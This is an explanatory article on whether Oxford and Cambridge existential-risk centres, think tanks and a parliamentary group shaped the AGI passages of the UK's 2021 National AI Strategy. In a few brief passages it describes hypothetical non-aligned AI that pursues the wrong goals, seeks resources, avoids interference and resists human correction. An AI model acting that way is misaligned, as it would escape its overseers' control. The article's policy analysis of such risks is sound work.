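# Existential-risk researchers, advocacy groups and the AGI language of the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy

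## What did the 2021 strategy say about AGI?

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published on 22 September, was the country's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. It set out a ten-year plan to make the UK what ministers called a global AI superpower. Nearly all of its more than sixty pages concern skills, research, data, computing power, business adoption and regulation, but two passages of about 300 words each discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built. In the second, the government said it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

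Several groups had been urging central government to prepare for risks of this sort. They included researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, a London think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and a parliamentary group for future generations. The evidence on whether their work explains the two passages starts with the text itself and the way officials produce such texts.

### The terms

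Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. A system could meet this definition without being conscious. The AI in everyday use in 2021 was narrower, with each program doing a single job such as filtering spam or recommending films.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want. Developers train modern systems on data against some measure of success, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A system may therefore learn to pursue the measure itself, or something that correlated with it during training, instead of what its developers intended. This fault is a nuisance in a spam filter, but a "non-aligned" AGI could pursue the wrong goal as competently as a person would, and people might find it hard to correct.

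That possibility is why some researchers class AGI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe from which the world eventually recovers does not count as existential. CLTR's June 2021 report, *Future Proof*, used "extreme risk" to cover both global catastrophic and existential risks. The strategy uses "extreme risks" in one AGI passage and "catastrophic risks" among its actions, without defining either term there. The word "existential" appears in the passages only in a footnote, as part of a magazine article's title.

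### How Whitehall drafts and clears a strategy

The Office for AI, the government unit in charge of AI policy across departments, wrote and published the strategy. It was also the secretariat to the AI Council, a panel of outside experts. By its own account, the Office went on to oversee the strategy's implementation, and it has since become part of the science department. An archive record of the UK government's web version lists the business department and the digital and culture department as joint creators, and the secretaries of state of both departments wrote forewords.

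The government's account of the drafting covers mainly outside contributions. In it, the government credits the AI Council, whose January 2021 Roadmap had called for a national strategy, with a central role in gathering evidence, and mentions a survey the Council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The account does not identify who proposed or wrote the AGI passages.

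For a document like this, officials in the lead team usually consult the departments whose responsibilities the draft touches, then settle minor points among themselves by letter. The list of those consulted must have been long, since the draft made promises on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Education, the Intellectual Property Office and others. Each had reason to check its own lines, and the second AGI passage involves both defence and the national security agencies.

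The next step is agreement among ministers. According to *Cabinet Government* (2013), a paper by the Better Government Initiative, which campaigns for better-run government, ministers should clear the text of every white paper, and of other important statements of new policy, with their colleagues. Most do this through a Cabinet committee, often without a meeting. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that in this procedure, known as a write-round, the minister who wants a decision writes to all members of the relevant committee and asks them to agree. A minister who disagrees can write to the chair, and the Cabinet secretariat then brokers an agreement or calls a meeting. A committee's decision binds every minister as if the full Cabinet had taken it. The process can be slow, and PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays* reported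 that the government was considering changes to speed it up.

The rule appears to cover the National AI Strategy, a formal Command Paper that the digital secretary presented to Parliament. There is no public record of who objected, if anyone did, or to what. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) reproduces a written answer in which a Cabinet Office minister, Abena Oppong-Asare, declined to give specific details of how ministers reach collective decisions, citing the practice of successive administrations and the need for a "safe space".

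The official publication page doesn't offer a draft either, only the final PDF and web versions. The PDF is labelled "Version 1.2", which implies earlier versions, though they may have been internal drafts or simply corrected copies. The two texts differ in places. For instance, the PDF defines AI by tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", where the web version has "normally performed by". The AGI passages are identical in both, so their wording was probably settled by the launch. The published text doesn't show whether that wording came from the drafting team, another department, an adviser or a minister's office, so anyone tracing its origin has to rely on indirect evidence.

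### "The longer term"

The first AGI passage is in an introductory chapter on how AI differs from other technologies, and it opens with a caution about forecasts. The UK government said that since the 1950s, waves of excitement about AI had given way to periods of disappointment, or "AI winters", while the promised advances had always remained "about 20 years away".

In the next paragraph, the drafters conceded that the emergence of AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but wrote that concern about AI safety and about systems out of line with human aims "is by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Three footnotes cite the magazine article, a computer scientist's book and a paper by the intelligence agency GCHQ. The sentence establishes that respectable people hold the worry, but the drafters offered no argument of their own that AGI is feasible or dangerous, and no estimate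 of when it might arrive. They had just described sixty years of failed predictions, so citing other people's concern was perhaps the only way they could raise the subject.

The government's "first focus" is on the economic and social outcomes of systems that exist today. It also takes "the firm stance" that it is critical to watch how the technology evolves, to take seriously the possibility of AGI and "more general AI", and to direct the technology actively in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". The first two commitments require little more than attention. The third would take substantial work, but its wording is so broad that almost any AI policy could count towards it. "Human-aligned" here describes the course of a whole technology, which is much looser than its technical sense of whether a given system pursues what its developers intended.

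The strategy's promise to keep watch also covers "more general AI", so it applies to AI systems that can do a wider range of tasks without being AGI. Even a reader who thinks AGI is impossible can accept that AI systems will take on a wider range of tasks.

The strategy goes on to say that full AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but that other challenges could come much sooner, and that AI could change the world as the combustion engine and the internet did, "long before any system 'wakes up.'" The phrase "wakes up" is misleading, since a system can be general and pursue the wrong goal without being conscious. The passage ends by describing a responsibility to look at "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" and to consider the "dual-use threats" that already exist, which come from technology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

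### "AI risk, safety, and long-term development"

The second passage comes about forty pages later, at the end of the chapter on governance, which the UK government called Pillar 3. It opens with a one-sentence paragraph in which the government says it takes seriously the risk of non-aligned AGI and the "unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world".

This is blunter than anything in the first passage, with no mention of science fiction or AI winters to soften it. The first passage illustrates its concern with choices that people make about AI, such as whether to use it for peace or war, while the sentence in Pillar 3 places the risk in the system itself. A non-aligned AGI could do harm even if everyone who built and used it meant well, which was the kind of danger alignment researchers had in mind. But the sentence commits the government only to taking the risk seriously.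 A government can do that while thinking the risk very unlikely, and the drafters gave no view on likelihood.

The strategy's next paragraph covers dangers "here and now": deepfakes, targeted misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. It mentions longer-term risks once, where the drafters wrote that the UK needs protection from bad actors who use AI and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

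The passage then says that the Office for AI will coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risks across government. It also lists several existing plans as contributions to safety. Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act, which covers business deals that affect national security, against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". A National Resilience Strategy will review the approach to emerging technologies, the Ministry of Defence will explain how it develops and uses AI, and a new research programme will support safety through its emphasis on AI theory. The centre of government and the security agencies will also consider AI together, in its narrow and more general forms, as "a top-level security issue". This last commitment went some way beyond monitoring, because it put general AI on the security agencies' agenda.

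### What the government undertook to do

The strategy makes four commitments that bear directly on long-term risk. They are scattered through the document, and the lists of actions at the end of the pillar chapters do not match the summary of key actions at the front.

| Undertaking | Place in the strategy | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Establish medium- and long-term horizon scanning to raise the government's awareness of AI safety | Summary of key actions only | Medium term |
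| Monitor progress in AI in a more precise and timely way | Text of the second AGI passage only | None |
| Coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term AI safety and risks, including technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure | Second AGI passage and Pillar 3 action 9 | None |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Summary of key actions and Pillar 3 action 10, in different words | Long term (next 12 months and beyond) in the summary; none in Pillar 3 |

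Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of future developments. In the summary, the term may refer to the closer monitoring described in the chapter or to part of the assessment, since the three activities would support one another, but the drafters did not connect them. The deadline for horizon scanning is the medium term, which is the next 6 months in the PDF and the next 6 to 12 months in the UK government's web version.

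The fourth undertaking appears in both lists, but its purpose differs. In the summary, the government will work with security and defence bodies and leading researchers to find out which public sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In Pillar 3, it will work with the same people to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary version includes advancing AI as an aim and covers only what the public sector can do. The Pillar 3 version is concerned only with the risks, and "prevent" is stronger than "mitigate", which allows that some harm will happen. Both versions commit the government only to understanding the matter, and neither mentions AGI.

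The difference has some practical importance. The Better Government Initiative notes that once ministers have cleared a policy, officials need not return to them over detailed implementation, so long as they keep to the agreed principles. Pillar 3 gave a team clear grounds to study how to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the summary gave equally clear grounds to study how government could speed AI up safely. The two versions may exist because an editor condensed the chapter for the front of the document, or because the lists preserve different stages of a negotiation. The published text is consistent with either explanation and doesn't show which wording came first.

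The AGI passages and the actions attached to them do not define AGI, although the strategy gives a working definition of AI and points to a legal one. They also do not explain "non-aligned". They include no budget for the four undertakings, although the strategy elsewhere names sums as small as £1 million, for data research at an international AI partnership. The Office for AI is to coordinate the assessment, but the passages set no date for its results and include no commitment to publish them.

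The UK government's press release for the strategy's launch, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, does not mention AGI or long-term risk from AI. It quotes the minister Chris Philp and fourteen supporters, including the government's chief scientific adviser and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind.

The strategy promised detailed plans for its first stage by the end of 2021, but they did not appear until 18 July 2022, as the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), subtitled *AI Action Plan*. This document reviewed progress pillar by pillar. Its review of governance covered an algorithmic transparency standard, a pilot hub for technical standards, the Defence AI Centre and a policy paper on regulation. It contains nothing on AGI, horizon scanning, the assessment of long-term risk or the work on catastrophic risks. The horizon scanning was then almost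 four months overdue under the PDF's timetable, but not due for another two months under the web version's. Departments may have done some of this work without reporting it, particularly the work involving the security agencies.

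## How did the Oxford and Cambridge centres reach government?

The university centres had been pressing central government on long-term risk for longer than any other group. Two of them, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge, worked mainly on existential risk, and a third, also at Cambridge, studied AI. Their researchers gave evidence to Parliament, met civil servants and in some cases went to work in government. These contacts are well documented, but there is much less evidence of what officials did as a result, and most of it comes from the centres, which had reason to overstate their influence.

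### The three centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's own researchers, wrote its fullest history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He recalls that FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

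Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong formalised two arguments behind the worry about non-aligned AGI. The first is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so its intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The second is that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so systems with quite different goals would tend to become dangerous in similar ways unless their designers prevented it. With Carl Shulman, they later modelled a race between AI developers in which a winner-takes-all prize could push competitors to put speed ahead of safety.

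FHI's policy work grew after 2017, when Allan Dafoe set up its programme on the governance of AI. The programme became the institute's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge dates from November 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study written for a national research assessment, its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER studies risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including pandemics and environmental damage. Its best-known report on AI, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), came out of a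 workshop with FHI. The report concerns people who use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks or propaganda, which officials could already foresee, rather than AI systems with the wrong goals.

Price was also academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Stephen Cave, its executive director, did much of the work with officials. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a second case study from the same assessment, covers LCFI's research on opaque algorithms, racial bias, threats to democracy and longer-term issues. Cave and a colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that talk of an international AI "race" could make development less responsible. In a 2019 paper, they argued that researchers and policymakers should stop treating short-term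 and long-term risks from AI as separate subjects. The strategy's drafters put AGI and deepfakes in the same passage, though they could have done so without reading the paper.

The three centres shared staff as well as ideas. Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's first executive director, and he later led projects at LCFI too. Price helped to found CSER and directed LCFI. If an official heard similar advice from all three centres, it was closer to one group's opinion than to three independent ones.

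### Into Parliament and the departments

In 2014 Ord and Nick Beckstead, both of FHI, wrote a chapter on managing existential risk from emerging technologies for the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. A civil servant looking for material on the subject could therefore have found some in a government publication seven years before the strategy. The chapter was one contribution to a collection of evidence and case studies, so its inclusion doesn't mean that ministers or officials agreed with it.

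Parliament was the most open route. Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers whom Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe. He gives no dates, and not all of the sessions can have influenced the strategy. Two of the eight, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, gave evidence on AI to a Commons committee in January 2023, after the strategy was published. Others, such as Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, specialised in biological risks.

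Sandberg also reports that in the institute's last years several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. A secondee in the Office for AI in the summer of 2021 would have been the most direct link between Oxford and the draft strategy. But he does not name the researchers or their departments, and a secondee elsewhere in government might never have seen the draft.

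Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had the most senior contacts of anyone at the three centres. His published biographies list the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office among the bodies he has advised, without saying when or about what. Sandberg describes Ord's advice to the office of the UN Secretary-General in his chapter on FHI's final years, but does not mention No 10. Ord therefore seems to have advised the centre of government, but the advice could as easily have been about pandemics as AI.

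There is better evidence that people in No 10 knew Ord's book, *The Precipice* (2020), in which he estimates the chances of various existential catastrophes. Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a speech about climate change to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021, the day the government published the strategy. Someone who worked on the speech had evidently come across Ord's ideas by then and could also have read a draft of the strategy, but nothing in the speech connects Ord's ideas to the strategy.

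### What Cambridge claimed in the 2021 research assessment

The UK's higher education funding bodies assess university research every few years and use the results to share out a large annual grant. In the 2021 round, called the Research Excellence Framework, a quarter of the marks were for "impact", meaning effects outside academia, for instance on policy, health or business. Universities claimed impact through short case studies, which panels graded on how far the effects reached and how much they mattered. Universities had a strong incentive to choose their best examples and present them well. The standard form has sections for the research, the impact and the corroborating sources, but none for what other organisations did or what would have happened anyway.

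Cambridge entered CSER and LCFI under philosophy, so both case studies rest on work by philosophers and may leave out other researchers' contacts with officials. The case studies were due in March 2021, about six months before the strategy came out, so they can show what access the centres had to government but not what the centres did about the strategy.

The strongest claim is for LCFI, which the University of Cambridge said was "partly responsible" for the inclusion of AI governance in the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body that the government set up in 2018. Cambridge's account begins in 2016, when a Commons committee agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body and recommended a standing commission on AI. LCFI then made the case for such a body in written evidence to a Lords committee on AI, and its researchers had several discussions with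 civil servants. Finally, the team in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) working out CDEI's remit consulted them several times. Cambridge acknowledged in the same passage that LCFI was "one of many organisations lobbying" for the change.

Cambridge's submission included a supporting statement from Cora Govett, a deputy director at DCMS. She wrote that Cave and LCFI gave her team "critical help" in establishing the need for a new body, that Cave "heavily shaped" CDEI's early programme of work, and that the LCFI team contributed to a discussion paper on targeting. Officials who agree to write such statements are likely to be favourable, but she was in a position to know and described particular pieces of work. Her statement is good evidence that LCFI changed how CDEI was set up. It is weaker evidence that CDEI would not have covered AI without LCFI, since many others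 were asking for the same thing.

By 2021 LCFI had a record of useful work with DCMS, one of the two departments behind the strategy. But the help Govett described was with the ethics of data and of AI systems already in use. She did not mention AGI or long-term risk, and neither did Cambridge in its account of LCFI's part in creating CDEI.

CSER's claims are broader and mostly less well supported. The University of Cambridge said that CSER's researchers had put existential risk on the agenda of high-level policy meetings, including a conference on deterrence at Ditchley Park and a meeting on biological threats at Wilton Park, both in November 2018. Its evidence for these is copies of web pages about the events. It also claimed a significant influence on the European Commission's white paper on AI, citing a copy of the advice that CSER submitted. These sources show that the events took place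 and what CSER told the Commission. Showing whether either had any effect would require evidence from policymakers, such as a changed draft or an official's account.

The claims about UK officials who might have worked on AI are modest. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* led to a series of workshops on propaganda and information campaigns, which CSER ran with the Alan Turing Institute and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A Lords committee cited the report in a footnote. CSER also helped create the parliamentary group for future generations and hosted its secretariat in the first year. Cambridge said the group had advised civil servants at DCMS.

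The support for that last claim is a statement from the group's own coordinator, not from anyone at DCMS. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who ran the secretariat from 2019, were also research affiliates of CSER, so the statement did not come from an independent source. It may well be accurate, but it doesn't replace an account from the civil servants, who could have said what the advice was about and whether they used it.

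In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, weeatquince (2025), one of the group's former organisers, criticises the movement's own reporting for the same weakness, saying that policy organisations often count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact when these are only evidence of work. By that standard, LCFI's part in shaping CDEI is the only change in UK government policy on AI in the two case studies that is supported by an official's statement.

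### Ord's plan for units inside government

Ord's *Three lines of defence*, which he submitted as written evidence to a Lords committee on risk, is much more specific than anything in the case studies. He wrote it shortly before the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March 2021. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He considered unaligned AI the largest single contributor, at about one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war. He called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ.

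He proposed a structure borrowed from company risk management. Departments would manage their own extreme risks through eight new Risk Ownership Units. A new Deputy National Security Adviser, with a small Office for Risk Management, would hold the units to account, and an independent institute outside government would audit and advise on the arrangement.

| Proposed unit | Home | Main concerns | Yearly cost |
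|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | Safety research, tracking AI progress, technical expertise in government | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department | Biological weapons and other threats beyond natural pandemics | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | Warming of more than six degrees | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | Keeping AI out of nuclear command, autonomous weapons, scenario exercises | £272,000 |
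| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | Storms, electromagnetic pulses, digital intrusion | £182,000 |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | Research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | Risk assessment and long-term spending rules | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | Nuclear safeguards, a treaty on risks to humanity's future | £172,000 |

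The AI unit would have had only three civil servants, although Ord ranked AI above every other risk. Most of the money for AI was in a separate fund for first projects, which would spend £2.19 million of its £4.14 million a year on AI. Ord wanted £570,000 of that to pay six experts to monitor AI progress and its effects on society, perhaps in a new body at the Alan Turing Institute. The other £1.62 million would bring technical specialists into departments through a placement scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American programme. He also asked for a pool of free computing power for AI safety and alignment researchers, but did not estimate its cost.

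The whole plan came to £8.26 million a year. Ord told the committee that philanthropists might add roughly £5 million and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. He drew the costed projects from specialists at FHI and CSER, so the document is the closest the two centres came to a joint list of requests to government.

It was also a request to a parliamentary committee, which can make recommendations to ministers but can't set up units in their departments. The AI unit would have been in the business department, the other department behind the strategy. Officials there may have read the evidence on Parliament's website or in the report version that FHI published in 2021, but no official appears to have said so publicly. None of the strategy's four undertakings on long-term risk created such a unit.

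### The 2019 proposals

On 16 December 2022 an account called weeatquince posted a set of UK proposals dealing only with AI safety, *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The post does not give the author's full name, but two other sources point to Sam Hilton. In the later retrospective, weeatquince signs as "Sam" and says he did most of the work running the parliamentary group's secretariat from March 2019 to early 2021. CSER's staff profile *Sam Hilton* names Hilton as the group's coordinator and says he spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, part of it leading the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy.

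Hilton took what he knew of good practice in nuclear safety and applied it to AI. He was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning AI that could bring rapid and radical changes in human welfare or power, with AGI as one possible form. He wanted the government to look at least 20 years ahead when it assessed catastrophic risks, whereas the National Risk Register, its public list of emergencies, covered only the next five. He proposed a shared record of cases in which AI systems behave unexpectedly, like the one nuclear operators use for accidents. He also suggested security clearances for staff at DeepMind, since a hostile state might try to steal its work.

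Hilton's most developed proposal was an independent regulator for technology companies and the government's own use of technology, modelled on the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Its inspectors would be technical experts with strong but seldom-used legal powers. They would set broad goals, leave each company to show how it met them, and check samples of projects and code. He thought a regulator that dealt with everyday faults would be better able to spot a serious one coming.

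Officials are unlikely to have seen this document before the strategy appeared, and it went online only 15 months afterwards. Hilton wrote it for people already worried about AI to use if they had a chance to talk to sympathetic policymakers. He says it was a personal project, that he isn't sure he ever planned to publish it, and that it falls short of the standard he would expect of policy research. He could still have used the ideas in conversation. He describes the notes as a test of his fit for policy work before he took up advocacy for future generations, but they cite a Lords report that he dates to May 2019, by which time he was already running the secretariat and meeting parliamentarians. There is no record of him discussing the ideas with anyone at the Office for AI.

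The notes are more useful as evidence of how things stood in 2019. Hilton observed that the Lords committee on AI had endorsed CSER's testimony on cybersecurity, dual-use technology and a possible arms race, but had not recognised risks from superintelligence, even though the committee was sympathetic and the centres had been giving evidence for several years.

Hilton did not think the government should go much further yet. He hoped it would recognise extreme risks from transformative AI "further down the line", but he was unsure whether it would be sensible to do so then, because experts disagreed about the risks. When he posted the notes in 2022, he added that he no longer thought governments needed to recognise existential risk from AI explicitly, as long as their rules could cope with it if it came. By then the government had done nearly the opposite, stating the risk of non-aligned AGI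 openly in the strategy without creating a regulator.

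## What did the parliamentary group for future generations do?

Hilton helped to run the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. An APPG is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a topic. It can hold events, carry out inquiries and write to ministers, and its members can raise its concerns in debates. Unlike a select committee, which is an official committee of either House with its own clerks, an APPG has no formal power to demand evidence and no right to a government response. Parliament gives APPGs no money, and charities or companies fund many of the more active ones.

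### A student project

The group began as a research project by three members of a Cambridge student society that CSER had supported. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024, a reprint of their original paper) compared bodies in six countries that represent people not yet born. Hungary's commissioner took on more than 200 substantive legal cases a year until a new government stripped the post of most of its powers. Israel's commission lapsed after one five-year term. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which can do little to block legislation, had lasted since 1993. For Britain, the students recommended starting with an APPG and working towards a full select committee. They counted AI among the emerging technologies that might cause a catastrophe, but their proposals concerned long-term policy in general.

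The group held its first meeting in October 2017. According to CSER (2017), it elected the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and Martin Rees as one of its officers. Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, told the meeting that a technology like AI was hard to regulate before anyone knew its full potential, but that this was also when people could do most to influence its development. Students ran the secretariat from CSER until March 2019.

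### The 2018 event on AI

On 19 July 2018 the group held an event in the House of Commons called "How do We Make AI Safe for Humans?", chaired by Rees. CSER published a detailed account of it. Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems, with no sudden take-off. He thought policymakers should worry less about machines seizing control than about people building systems too complex to understand or secure. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, doubted that there was any intelligence more general than the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, and spoke mostly about work and inequality.

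Bostrom disagreed with them. He saw a very real chance that a superior general AI would emerge within a few decades. He argued that such systems were virtually certain to harm humanity sooner or later if people could not keep them acting as intended. He also warned against an international race to build them. The last speaker, Shahar Avin of CSER, thought it was nearly impossible for governments to regulate algorithms and much easier to regulate computing hardware, though they knew little about what people used the hardware for.

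The parliamentarians who came therefore heard the case for taking non-aligned AGI seriously from its best-known advocate, three years before the strategy. They also heard two other experts play down the concern. CSER's account doesn't name any MPs or officials in the audience. weeatquince (2020) recalls in *APPG on Future Generations impact report* that few parliamentarians but many outside guests attended the group's events in this period.

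The event was one of a series on technological risk that was also due to cover biotechnology, environmental management and nuclear risks. The group's chair wrote in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term* that the series had ended and that the group was launching an inquiry into how policymakers consider the long term. The group never published that inquiry.

### Staff, money and the share that went to AI

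From March 2019, grants paid for a small professional secretariat. Hilton worked four days a week and Caroline Baylon one, and Natasha Brian joined them full time in spring 2020. The first funders were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so much of the money came from donors with a particular interest in existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

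The group's first 15 months cost about £38,000, and membership rose from 23 to 75. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the cost of the next 13 months, from June 2020 to June 2021, at about £63,500, which paid for roughly 1.7 full-time staff. Membership grew from 80 to 108, or about 7.5% of all MPs and peers, though Brian and Hilton considered only seven MPs highly engaged. Hilton cut his hours to a day a week or less at the end of 2020, partly because money was short, so he had only a marginal role in the months before the strategy came out.

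Both impact reports include a breakdown of staff time, which the secretariat estimated afterwards.

| Activity | March 2019 to May 2020 | June 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Bill campaign | 25% | 25% |
| Inquiry into long-term policymaking, without its events | 20% | 10% |
| Paper on risk management | Not listed | 12.5% |
| Pilot scheme for checking bills for long-term effects | Not listed | 2.5% |
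| Other policy research | 15% | Not listed |
| Other campaigns and support | 5% | 10% |
| Events | 10% | 15% |
| Recruiting members | 5% | 5% |
| Administration and networking | 20% | 20% |

AI is not listed separately in either period. In the first, weeatquince includes it under other policy research as a "shallow dive", one of six on subjects that included biosecurity and climate change. The deeper research was on long-term decisions, extreme risks and regulating emerging technology. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a later recommendation to donors, lists research on large language models among the things the group would like to do with more money.

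This was partly a choice. In his introduction to the 2020 report, Hilton argued that even if the best programmers should work on AI alignment, people with a talent for policy should not necessarily work on AI, and might achieve more on resilience, economic policy or the design of institutions.

One item in the 2020 report bears on the strategy. weeatquince says the secretariat's research had provided "useful advice to civil servants working on AI policy", but he doesn't name the department or describe the advice. This may be the contact Cambridge meant when it told the research assessors that the group had advised DCMS officials. If so, the group had a link to one of the two departments behind the strategy. But the report covers the period to May 2020, more than seven months before the AI Council's Roadmap called for a national strategy.

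### The Future Generations Bill and the paper on risk

The group's largest campaign, led by its co-chair Lord Bird and his team at *The Big Issue* magazine, was for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. According to a House of Lords Library summary, which a reader posted beneath Brian and Hilton's report, the bill would have required the government to publish a "future generations impact assessment" with any proposed change in policy, tax or spending. It would also have created a commissioner to act as guardian of future people's interests. Had the bill been law in 2021, the National AI Strategy would presumably have needed such an assessment.

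The first version of the bill fell with the 2019 election, and in March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill "as it stands". The secretariat helped to redraft it to appeal to Conservatives. Bird introduced the new version in the Lords in May 2021, and Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, took a bill forward in the Commons the following month. Private members' bills rarely become law, and supporters use them mostly for campaigning. Sixty-six MPs met young campaigners for the bill in one week in January 2021, so the bill probably did more than anything else to make the group known in Parliament.

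The paper on risk management was aimed at officials. Hilton and Baylon wrote it in their CSER roles, with separate funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, after interviewing twelve current and former civil servants. It considered what the government should learn from COVID-19 about preparing for other disasters. They criticised, among other things, the government's reliance on "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and its habit of assessing risks only a short way ahead. These criticisms were about method and would apply to many kinds of risk, including floods and AI.

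The group launched the paper in February 2021. Founders Pledge told donors that 32 parliamentarians attended the launch, as well as civil servants. Brian and Hilton list 32 people in total, including nine MPs, fourteen peers, and nine officials and parliamentary staff.

### The Lords committee

The group's other main success was a House of Lords committee on risk. Rees asked for it with the support of 16 other members of the group, and it was one of only three special inquiry committees the Lords agreed to in 2020. weeatquince wrote that nobody else was calling for a general investigation of how the UK managed risk. Such a request is easier to trace than most lobbying, although the pandemic must have made other peers more willing to agree.

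The Lords appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 15 October 2020. Its members included Rees and Lord Browne, a research affiliate of CSER. The committee took evidence on AI as one of several case studies, and on 13 January 2021 it questioned four witnesses on technology, including Beard and LCFI's Stephen Cave. Beard complained that the government's classified risk assessment covered only the immediate future and gave systemic risks very little attention (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

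Cave, from Cambridge, told the peers that AI was a general technology, more like steam or electricity than a single, distinct risk. He thought it was wrong to put it on a chart next to flooding. He said officials should start with bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI made each of them more likely. Ord, from Oxford, took a different approach in his written evidence to the same committee, putting unaligned AI at the top of a list of separate risks.

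The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) on 3 December 2021, ten weeks after the strategy. The report concluded that the government was too secretive about risk, was biased against preparing for unlikely but severe events, and should build general resilience instead of trying to forecast each disaster. Its summary draws no conclusion about AI, and the closest it comes is a remark that technological advances have increased the threat from people who misuse technology. None of the section headings mentions AI, and the eleven boxes cover subjects such as space weather, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir. Ministers replied in March 2022 that they agreed with the "spirit" of the report (UK Government, *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2022).

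The report came too late to affect the strategy, but the hearings ended in June 2021, so officials could have followed them. Penny Mordaunt, the minister who gave evidence, was at the Cabinet Office, not at either of the departments responsible for the strategy.

### How the group scored itself

In their 2021 report, Brian and Hilton rated the importance of each policy change they claimed and gave it two percentages, which weeatquince defines in his 2025 retrospective. Attribution is the group's share of all the meaningful work that outside organisations did to bring about the change. The counterfactual score is the probability that the change would not have happened without the group.

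Attribution and counterfactual scores can differ widely. Suppose officials have already decided on a policy and one charity lobbies for it. The charity did all the outside work, so its attribution is 100%, but its counterfactual score is zero. Attribution also has to add up to 100% across all the organisations involved, whereas ten groups could each claim a counterfactual score of 100% if each took a step without which the change would have failed.

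The group's most relevant claim is about the national risk assessment. In the Integrated Review of March 2021, the government promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". Brian and Hilton gave the group 85% for attribution and 67% for counterfactual impact, meaning they thought it had done most of the outside work but that there was about a one in three chance the government would have made the promise without it.

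Brian and Hilton's best evidence is a letter in which the Deputy National Security Adviser thanked Hilton and said his work had contributed to the Integrated Review. Like Govett's statement about LCFI, it came from an official in a position to know. In a private email in November 2020, Cabinet Office staff had also promised a review of the method. Brian and Hilton cite attendance at the launch of the risk paper too, but the launch was three months after the email and can't have prompted the promise.

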